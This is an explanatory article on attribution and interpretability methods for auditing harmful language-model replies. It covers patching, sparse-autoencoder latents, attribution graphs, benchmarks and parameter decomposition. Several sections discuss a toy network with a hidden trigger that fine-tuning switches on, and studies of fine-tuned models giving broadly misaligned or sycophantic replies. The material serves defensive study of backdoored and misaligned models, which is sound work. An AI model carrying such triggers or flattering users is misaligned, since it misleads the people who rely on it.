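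Researchers measured how far six methods departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.66 and strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and LIME 0.07. On sequences of varied punctuation marks, the gradient's preference for particular marks scored 0.56, against 0.18 for integrated gradients. ModernBERT usually had weaker position preferences than the older BERT but stronger word preferences, so it was not less biased overall.

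Two common faithfulness measures did not distinguish the gradient from the other methods, because both were close to zero for every method on models that had learned nothing.

Kamp and colleagues also tested whether the method that differs most from the rest is the most biased. In all six combinations of model and dataset, that method had the strongest position preference, and in four it also had the strongest word preference. On real sentences about cause and effect, the pattern held for both models on the positive examples, but the method that differed most was integrated gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT.

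That is weak support for distrusting outliers. If most methods are close to an even spread, the one furthest from even will also be furthest from the others, so the two findings are partly the same. An outlier can also be right. On the example network, integrated gradients disagrees with the gradient, gradient times input, connection weights and basic LRP, but it is the only one of the five that detects the trigger. A better check for position bias is to move the suspect phrase elsewhere in the prompt and see whether it keeps its score.

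### No method leads everywhere

If one method were reliably the most accurate, an auditor could use it and ignore the rest. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested this on artificial data with 20 features, most of them pure noise. His own method, AGOP-IxG, is gradient times input with the gradient filtered to keep the directions that matter most across the training data. These are the average rank correlations with the true scores:

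| Method | Linear | Non-linear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Among the established methods, LIME ranked first on linear data and last on the other two kinds. AGOP-IxG scored best on all three by this measure, but LIME was better at picking the top features on linear data, and SHAP was better by 0.001 on the non-linear task. Katakam also removed the top features from two real datasets and retrained the model. The five methods performed almost equally in that test, and AGOP-IxG came last on one of the datasets.

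The "true scores" for the non-linear and interaction tasks are somewhat questionable, because Katakam defined them as the slope of the formula times the feature's value. This definition gives a term $x^2$ a score of $2x^2$, although the term contributes only $x^2$, and it favours methods of the same form as his own. It doesn't account for LIME's poor results, though. A noise feature should score zero under any definition, but LIME gave noise features 17% of its credit on linear data and over 60% on the other two tasks.

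In *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, Fluri (2024) also found that the best method depended on the test. DeepLIFT had the most predictive power in most cases but did less well on infidelity, a measure of how badly attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input. All the methods got worse as the features became more correlated.

### Voting and averaging

When no method is reliably best, a majority vote doesn't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on which methods are included. Of the seven methods in the first table, four favour the trigger and three favour the topic word. Leaving out Garson's algorithm, which favours the trigger because of a mistake, makes it a tie. Adding gradient times input, which does the same calculation as basic LRP on a ReLU network, then gives the topic word a majority of four to three.

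Attribution methods can all agree and still be wrong. The gradient, gradient times input and occlusion all assign zero to each of the two redundant phrases, although removing both phrases removes the entire output. Katakam calls agreement between methods a circular test of quality, because methods score well on it by resembling one another.

Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, which lets the developer control how much the methods disagree. Such a model may be simpler to explain, but an auditor can't conclude from agreement alone that the attribution scores are correct.

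Averaging has a better theoretical argument behind it. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) proposed it to make explanations of images harder to manipulate. If $s^*$ is the true score and $\bar{s}$ is the average of $k$ methods' scores, then

$$(\bar{s} - s^*)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (s_j - s^*)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (s_j - \bar{s})^2.$$

The squared error of the methods' average attribution is never larger than the mean of their squared errors. For example, suppose the trigger's true contribution is 1, integrated gradients gives 1 and basic LRP gives 0. Their average is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, while the two methods' squared errors average 0.5. Averaging is therefore better than picking one of the two at random, but worse than using integrated gradients, which has no error here.

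The argument also assumes that the methods are equally good estimates of one true explanation, but a sensitivity and a contribution measure different things. Averaging all seven rows of the table gives 0.52 for the trigger and 0.48 for the topic word. None of the methods produced this near tie, and the average mixes several units.

Averaging scores across methods can also hide a conflict. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three methods that score a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The average is zero, which makes the feature look irrelevant. The paper instead averages the methods' rankings and applies a penalty when the signs conflict, so the feature keeps some importance. It uses DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP, but the first two usually agree closely, so their scores are hardly independent evidence.

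*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights in the average to optimise a stated property, such as infidelity. This makes the average more defensible because it specifies what "better" means, but the auditor can't then use the same measure as an independent check. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree with each other, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out.

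### Resolve the disagreement with an experiment

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices: what a feature's absence means, the reference, the path from it, how the method perturbs the input, and what quantity it passes back through the network. An auditor can remove the avoidable differences first and then test what is left:

1. **Use the same model.** A simpler stand-in won't do, even if it makes the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets that models with matching predictions could have very different attributions, especially when one was linear and the other built from decision trees.
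2. **Match the output.** Both methods should explain the same logit, log-probability or difference, for the same token or passage.
3. **Match the features.** If one method scores tokens and the other scores sentences, rerun one of them at the other's level. Keep the signs.
4. **Match the baseline and other settings.** *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, points out that a single method can disagree with itself when the baseline or the occlusion settings change.
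5. **Recompute**, and write down what each set of scores predicts for a particular change to the prompt.
6. **Make the change** and re-score the original reply.

Suppose that, in the example network, gradient times input still gives the trigger a score of 0 and integrated gradients gives it 1 after the auditor has matched everything. If the scores are read as predictions about deleting the trigger, the first predicts no change in the output and the second predicts a fall of 1. Deletion lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, so the integrated gradients prediction is correct. If the auditor instead weakens the trigger from 1 to 0.9, the output stays at 1.5, as the gradient predicted. Deletion is normally the relevant test for explaining a harmful reply already on file.

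The auditor should also delete the suspect phrases together, because deleting them one at a time only repeats occlusion. If the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, the phrases interact, and the auditor should report them as a group. How to divide the credit within that group depends on which axioms the auditor prefers, and running the model again can't settle it.

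## Attribute the behaviour to internal activations

Deleting a phrase from the prompt can show that the phrase caused a harmful reply, but not how the model processed it. To repair the model, a developer needs to know which components carried the phrase's influence. In a transformer, the auditor can score attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer, each of which moves its own information between tokens), the feed-forward (MLP) blocks that follow them, or single neurons inside those blocks.

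### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts, one that produces the harmful reply and a similar one that doesn't. The auditor runs the harmful prompt $x$ again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the harmless prompt $x'$. If $h(x)$ is the activation of component $H$ on prompt $x$, the score is

$$s_H = f(x) - f\big(x \text{ with } H \text{ set to } h(x')\big).$$

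In the example network at $a = b = 1$, the trigger neuron contributes 3 to the harm score, the cancelling neuron contributes −2 and the topic neuron contributes 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The table shows the scores relative to two other prompts, a harmless one with no trigger and one with the trigger at half strength. Both keep the topic word.

| Activation replaced | Score, trigger absent ($a = 0$) | Score, trigger halved ($a = 0.5$) |
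|---|---|---|
| Trigger neuron | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cancelling neuron | −2 | −1.5 |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 |
| Topic neuron | 0 | 0 |

Removing the trigger from the prompt lowers the harm score by 1, but the trigger neuron scores 3 and the cancelling neuron scores −2. Together, the two neurons turn the trigger into a step that rises to 1 and then stays flat, so halving the trigger has no effect on the output even though each neuron has a large score. The cancelling neuron looks like a safeguard on its own because patching it raises the harm score to 3.5, but it is part of what produces the step. Each number in the table correctly predicts the result of its own patch, but no single neuron's score describes what the two neurons do together.

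*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common argument that patching is better than adding noise or setting activations to a constant, because it gives each component only values it would take on some prompt. But the combination of values can still be impossible. Patching the trigger neuron alone sets it to 0 while the cancelling neuron stays at 2, a state that no value of $a$ produces.

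Patching also takes one run per component, so patching a thousand components takes a thousand runs, and testing every pair would take another 499,500. Components may not combine linearly, so a complete account of $n$ components would require patching every subset, which takes $2^n$ runs according to Arora and colleagues.

### Estimating all the patches at once

Attribution patching replaces those separate runs with a first-order estimate:

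$$s_H \approx \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial H}.$$

Attribution patching applies gradient times input to activations, using the harmless prompt as the baseline. It scores every component with one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass.

The estimate is exact in the example network because $y$ is the sum of the three neurons' contributions. The trigger's gradient is zero because its two paths cancel, but scoring the neurons separately keeps the paths from cancelling.

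A flat region later in the network again makes the gradient understate a component's effect. Suppose a component supplies all of the 6 that enters a sigmoid function, whose output is the probability of a harmful word. Setting the component to zero lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5. But the sigmoid's slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a drop of about 0.015. An auditor can use attribution patching to shortlist components and then patch those exactly, but the shortlist may omit a component that feeds into a flat region.

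### When other components compensate

Ablation can understate what a component did, because later components respond to its absence. Consider a main component and a backup that reads both the trigger and the main component:

$$m = a, \qquad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9a - m), \qquad \text{harm} = m + u.$$

At $a = 1$, the main component produces the entire harm score of 1 and the backup outputs zero. Setting $m$ to zero activates the backup, which outputs 0.9, so the harm score falls by only 0.1. If the auditor instead sets $m$ to zero and holds the backup at its original value of zero, the harm score falls by 1. Attribution patching also gives the main component a score of 1, because a tiny change in $m$ does not activate the backup.

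The score of 0.1 is the right one for a developer who plans to delete the main component, because the model would still produce the harmful reply without it. To explain the recorded reply, the auditor should use the score of 1. The two scores differ only in whether the later components recompute, so the auditor should write down which version they ran.

Compensation is harder to detect than the redundancy between two phrases. Both phrases were present in the original prompt, but the backup component has an activation of zero with or without the trigger, so it scores zero under patching, ablation and attribution patching. To find it, the auditor has to ablate the main component and see which later activations change. Many will change for reasons other than compensation, so the auditor then ablates the likeliest ones together with the main component.

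### Latents behind misaligned replies

Attribution methods can score heads and neurons, which are part of the model's architecture, or directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a latent, and many latents have a meaning that a person can describe.

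Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used such latents at OpenAI to search for the causes of misaligned replies in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. OpenAI researchers had previously compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning, picked the latents whose activations had changed most, and tested each one by steering, which means adding or subtracting the latent's direction while the model generates text. That procedure requires two closely related models, and the latents that changed most may not be the ones that caused the behaviour.

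The newer method scores latents in a single model. It uses pairs of completions that the model itself wrote for the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at a middle layer on prompt token $t$, $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts. Let $L$ be the log-loss of a completion, which rises as the completion becomes less likely. The quantity of interest is how much the loss would rise if the activation along $d_i$ returned to its average:

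$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L\big(\text{with } \bar{a} \cdot d_i \text{ in place of } a_t \cdot d_i\big) - L\big(\text{unchanged}\big).$$

OpenAI's SAEs typically have 2 million latents, so an exact calculation would need millions of runs. With $g_t$ as the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, the first-order estimate is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

The score is large when the direction is unusually active on the prompt and increasing its activation would make the completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the score for the well-behaved completion, and average the difference over many pairs.

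Suppose a direction is 2 above its average on some token, and its gradient is −0.3 for the misaligned completion and 0.1 for the aligned one. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.2, a difference of 0.8. Both calculations use the same activation because they share a prompt, so only the gradients distinguish a direction that causes misalignment from one that supports any reply to this prompt. In Nguyen's terms, this is a span-level question.

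The formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, the part that determines which latents are active. A latent's direction can therefore get a score on a token where the encoder would have left that latent inactive.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models:

| | Broad misalignment | Undesirable validation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information | sometimes endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't |
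| Completion pairs | 35 | 148 |
| Latents selected | 100 | 100 |
| Increase from steering with the top latent | 53% | 40% |

The researchers steered with each selected latent, either subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations or adding it to those of a separate model without the behaviour. In the first study, GPT-5 graded the results. In both studies, the 100 latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than 100 chosen by the older method of comparing activations, and more of them changed the behaviour.

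The same latent ranked first in both studies. The tokens most closely aligned with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activate it most are long political arguments. Steering with it made a model write in an aggressive, incendiary style, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. It also steered the aligned models towards either behaviour more strongly than any other latent they tested.

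### What steering leaves open

Steering is better causal evidence than the attribution score because it changes the activations and runs the model with those changes. Adding the provocative latent to an aligned model made it misbehave, so increasing that latent is enough to produce the behaviour in that model. If subtracting a latent from the misaligned model reduces misalignment, the misalignment depends at least partly on that latent.

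Neither result establishes that the latent caused any of the 35 misaligned replies. In the example network, adding 3 to the topic neuron raises the harm score by 3, although that neuron contributed only 0.5 to the original output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly distinguish gradients, which identify latents that could produce a completion, from attribution, which is meant to identify those that did. Adding a latent to a different model tests whether it could produce the behaviour.

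The provocative latent's breadth may also mean that it is a shared cause of two kinds of misbehaviour, or that it generally makes a model less restrained, whatever the original cause was. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the overlap surprising and say it needs more attention. An auditor could narrow this down by calculating the exact $\Delta L$ for the 100 selected latents on the original prompts. With 35 pairs, that takes 3,500 ablations, each scored on two completions, which is feasible on a small model.

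The method also needs prompts that sometimes lead to good replies and sometimes to bad ones. If a trigger phrase produces the harmful reply every time, there is no good reply to the same prompt to compare it with.

### Attribution graphs

Unlike a latent's score, attribution graphs show what activated the latent and how it affected the reply to a single prompt. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025. The nodes are tokens, features and output logits, and each edge represents one node's contribution to another.

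The graph describes a replacement model, in which a trained component called a transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. A transcoder computes a block's output from a large set of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. For *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of web text. They used 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in all, for a model whose activations have 768 dimensions.

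The method then fixes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from the real run. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum, so an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the weights that connect it to its target. As with CP-LRP, the graph therefore misses any influence the trigger had by redirecting the model's attention.

Transcoders don't reproduce the original blocks perfectly. An error term for each layer and token holds the difference between the real output and the stand-in's output, and adding these terms back makes the final logits match exactly. In the example network, a stand-in might replace the trigger and cancelling neurons with one feature that contributes 0.8. The topic feature contributes 0.5, and the error term supplies the remaining 0.2:

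$$1.5 = 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2.$$

One feature worth 0.8 is much easier to read than two neurons worth 3 and −2. But the exact match is no evidence that the graph is right, because the error term guarantees the match. The error term has no description and no incoming edges, so about 13% of the harm score has no explanation. It is also specific to this prompt, so if the auditor edits the prompt, the error changes by an amount they can't predict from the graph.

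Error terms can also cancel. Terms of 2 and −1.8 would leave the same net 0.2, but would make up three quarters of everything flowing into the output by absolute size. An auditor who presents a graph should therefore report the unexplained share in absolute values, and how often the replacement model predicts the same next token without its error terms. The auditor can then patch the highlighted features in the original model to test whether the graph's explanation holds there too.

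### A benchmark with known comparisons

Developers of these methods used to test them on tasks and measures of their own choosing. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them under the same conditions. Its main track asks each method for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. There are four tasks:

- naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
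- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the question
- multiple-choice science questions from grade school

Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual version, and the models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B.

The test keeps a circuit $C$ intact and patches everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the original and counterfactual answers, faithfulness is

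$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. It is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for one that matches the model. Plotting it for circuits of increasing size gives the faithfulness curve. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

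The example network illustrates how the two can disagree. Using the harm score as $m$ and zero inputs as the counterfactual, compare two ways of ordering the neurons:

| Order of adding neurons | Faithfulness with 1, 2 and 3 neurons | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score: trigger, topic, cancelling | 2, 2.33, 1 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| Absolute score: trigger, cancelling, topic | 2, 0.67, 1 | 1.06 | 0.61 |

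The first order scores higher on CPR, because leaving out the cancelling neuron makes the circuit more harmful than the model. The second scores better on CMD, because it matches the model's behaviour more closely. Mueller and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that promote a behaviour and CMD to explain the whole process, including when the behaviour is undesirable. An auditor who reads only the CPR leaderboard may choose a method that overlooks components that suppress the harmful reply.

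Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report how later entries did on the benchmark's private test set. These are some of the CPR scores:

| Method | GPT-2, recipient task | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, recipient task | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
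| The same with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Combination of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The estimate lost a lot of accuracy on the recipient task and none on the colour questions. Integrated gradients recovered much of that accuracy, and on Qwen it did better than exact patching. This can happen because the test keeps or removes groups of connections, whereas exact patching measures each connection with all the others in place. Exact patching therefore has the same weakness as deleting one phrase at a time.

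A random ordering scores about 0.25 on CPR, so plain attribution patching of whole components was barely better than chance on the recipient task. This is partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes circuits built from whole components large.

Arad and colleagues also describe an entry that resampled the training data to remove connections whose scores were positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. This improved results on several tasks, but the method did worse than integrated gradients on colour questions with Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. The colour task has only 110 training examples, while the recipient task has 10,000. An auditor who starts with one harmful reply can't check for unstable signs until they collect similar prompts.

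MIB's second track tests whether a method can locate a named concept inside the activations. SAE features did no better there than individual neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from labelled examples of the concept. An auditor who already has a specific suspicion may therefore do better to learn a direction for it from labelled examples than to look for it among an SAE's features.

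### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns an order in which to add components to a circuit. Its name comes from the nesting, as each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step does the following:

1. It picks a random budget $k$ and a pair of prompts, one original and one counterfactual.
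2. It converts the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$.
3. It runs the model on the original prompt, with each component's activation blended between its normal value (mask 1) and its counterfactual value (mask 0).
4. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent to favour the original answer.

Because the budget is random, one training run covers circuits of every size. Older methods for learning masks usually need a separate run for each size, and sweeping over sizes with them took about 50 times as much compute.

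When Arora and colleagues wrote, the method led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. However, a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the correct answer, on average, 5.6 times as strongly as the full model did, so they were very effective at the task but poor copies of the model. In the example network, the same training would rank the cancelling neuron last, even though only the trigger neuron has a larger effect.

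Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits, so they added a measure called compactness, which rewards small circuits that still favour the original answer. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component. Matryoshka attribution only ranks components. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so an auditor can't use the scores to say what share of a harmful reply came from one component.

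Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly but differed clearly on MLP blocks. Exact patching, AttnLRP and the other strong methods mostly agreed with Matryoshka attribution. An auditor who has only gradient scores can therefore check the MLP blocks by patching each one exactly, which is practical because a model has only one per layer.

All of this evidence comes from narrow tasks. The answers are short and known in advance, each prompt has a matching counterfactual, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. A long harmful reply may have no matching counterfactual. Some rankings transferred between related tasks, such as subtraction, addition and calculations with months, but that doesn't show they would transfer to deception or dangerous advice. Arora and colleagues studied refusals, but in that work they scored weights instead of activations.

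### Does the component mean anything?

Locating a neuron helps an auditor more if someone can say what it responds to. For years, most researchers thought this was usually impossible. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It found just over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 for predicting the neuron's activity. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, under a looser threshold that requires explanations to capture more than half of the variance. Researchers usually attributed this difficulty to superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because it has more concepts than neurons. SAEs became popular as a way to separate those concepts.

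On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who had started the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. His best-known example is an image neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as an arbitrary mixture, but Cammarata says it detects a V shape that the two have in common.

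Zvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% figure measures how well a short text predicts activations, while the 90% figure is a judgement about whether a neuron's activations belong together. The figures also come from different models. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where the thresholds are set, especially for weak activations. A technical companion paper was still to come.

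Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. Hindustan Times also reports his concern that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could serve a harmful purpose in combination with others. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts, a co-author of Matryoshka attribution, regards the essay as little more than a hunch.

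Nanda's concern about combinations would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In the example network, the trigger neuron and the cancelling neuron both respond only to the trigger phrase, so "detects the trigger" is a fair description of each, yet one raises the harm score and the other lowers it. Cammarata also says that neuron descriptions fit weak activations least well, because those include looser associations. If a neuron was only weakly active on the harmful prompt, its usual label may not describe what it contributed, and the auditor should look at other prompts that activate it to the same degree.

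## Attribute the behaviour to trained weights

Patching an activation changes only one run of the model, so a developer has to change the weights to repair the model permanently. A weight can be responsible for a harmful reply because it carries out part of the computation behind the reply, or because training changed it in a way that introduced the behaviour.

These can be different weights. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the cancelling neuron in the example network had a bias of 0 instead of −1:

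$$y_{\text{before}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5b).$$

Before fine-tuning, the trigger has no effect, and the network outputs 0.5 at $a = b = 1$. Fine-tuning raises this output to 1.5 by changing one bias. The harmful computation also depends on the weights of both trigger neurons, which fine-tuning left unchanged. A developer who compared the two versions would find the changed bias. One who studied only the final model would learn how the trigger works, but not that fine-tuning had activated it.

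### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method use a network's weights to score its inputs. Scoring the weights themselves is harder, partly because a large weight may do nothing useful. A network that handles more signals than it has dimensions also forms unwanted connections between unrelated signals. Arora and colleagues reproduced this in a toy network that squeezes 128 inputs through 16 dimensions, where they knew which connections between inputs and outputs should exist. Matryoshka attribution and a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path both identified those connections far better than connection size did.

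Even a perfect ranking of single weights can miss how a network divides up its work. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 1.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer turns the input $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 3)$ and the input $(1, -1)$ into $(1, -1)$, using all four weights each time. But the first term on the right produces the whole output for $(1, 1)$ and contributes nothing for $(1, -1)$, while the second term does the reverse. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which detects one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. Parameter decomposition searches for a split like this in a trained network.

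### From gradients to adversarial ablation

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. They wanted parts with three properties:

- the parts add up to the original weights
- the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input
- each part is as simple as possible, spanning few layers and few ranks

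They call the first property faithfulness, but here it means that the components add up to the original weights. It doesn't measure how well a score predicts the effect of an ablation. The property is easy to satisfy, since even a list of every neuron's weights meets that condition. The other two properties make a decomposition informative.

For each input, the method estimates every part's importance from gradients, runs the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring parts, and adjusts the parts so that the output matches the original. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks. But each part took as much memory as the whole network, the user had to choose $k$ in advance, and the gradient-based estimates of importance can be wrong.

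In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their parts are rank-one matrices, each confined to a single layer, which take far less memory. A small trained network replaces the gradients and the choice of $k$. It predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each part on each input, which is meant to say how far one can ablate the part without changing the output. Training then multiplies each part by a random number

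$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

A part with $g = 1$ stays at full strength, while a part with $g = 0$ can have any strength from zero to full. The training objective rewards matching the original output and penalises high values of $g$. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones. Both versions treat the biases as a single part that is always active, so neither could isolate the altered bias in the example above.

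*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted the stochastic method to transformers. According to the paper, random strengths also keep training from getting stuck, because a part with $g = 0$ still switches on sometimes and can prove useful.

Random ablation can miss parts whose effects cancel. In the network before fine-tuning, the two trigger neurons contribute 3 and −3 to the output. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, but removing both changes nothing. When the two are ablated at independent random strengths, the average error is only 1. With a hundred such pairs, the errors would mostly offset and come to about 12 in a typical run, although the worst combination would give 300.

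Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the worst combination during training. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows:

1. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. A leftover term holds whatever the parts miss, so the total is exact.
2. A second network reads the model's activations and predicts the causal importance of every part at every token.
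3. The method weakens the supposedly unimportant parts, first at random and then in whichever combination gradient ascent finds most damaging.
4. It adjusts the parts and the second network to keep the output unchanged under both kinds of ablation, while penalising high importance and parts that many tokens need.

### A small language model in 10,000 parts

The researchers, half of them at Goodfire, applied this method to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model that they had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and processing a token required 205 on average. The second network is much bigger than the model it helps to explain. Based on its stated dimensions, it has about 400 million weights in its transformer layers alone.

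Many parts have a recognisable function, such as responding to coordinating conjunctions like "and" and "but". Parts of attention layers usually span several heads. In one layer, a pair of parts makes several heads attend to the preceding tokens, so an auditor who scored each head separately would divide one mechanism among the heads.

The decomposition reproduces the original model only roughly. With only the parts marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The supposedly unimportant parts also matter in some combinations. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every combination, since an adversary can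 exploit random noise in unused parts. However, they say they have no satisfying rule for how much resistance is enough.

### Two predictions traced through the weights

In the first case study, Bushnaq and colleagues examined why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. They searched for the parts needed for this prediction and graphed how those parts influence one another. In the strongest path, an attention layer carries information about gender from "princess" to the position of "lost". Another path responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. When the researchers removed the attention part at the end of the strongest path, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

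The number of parts in the graph depended heavily on whether the search included adversarial ablation:

| Search method | Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability with the other parts set adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial ablation | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Without it | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part graph is easy to read, gives the right answer more confidently than the full model, and even works for "The lady lost". But it leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions, so it identifies a mechanism that can produce the word, not everything the model did to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by masking components without an adversarial test. For an auditor, a small set of weights that reproduces a harmful reply is therefore weak evidence that the other weights played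 no part.

The second case study concerns closing brackets. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Two parts in later layers matter most. The probability falls to 0.158 without one, 0.243 without the other, and 0.046 without both. With both removed, the model favours other closing symbols, which suggests that it still represents that something is open, but not which kind of bracket. These parts depend on attention layers that bring information forward from "<", and the later of these layers relies partly on the earlier one's output.

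The bracket example also shows how an ablation can mislead. Removing the outputs of an early attention layer from the real model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the 158-part graph, with each part at the strength given by its causal importance, left the probability near 1. An auditor who tested only this simplified graph would have concluded that the layer was irrelevant.

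### An edit by hand

If a part does only one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They kept the pattern it responds to and replaced the pattern it writes with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

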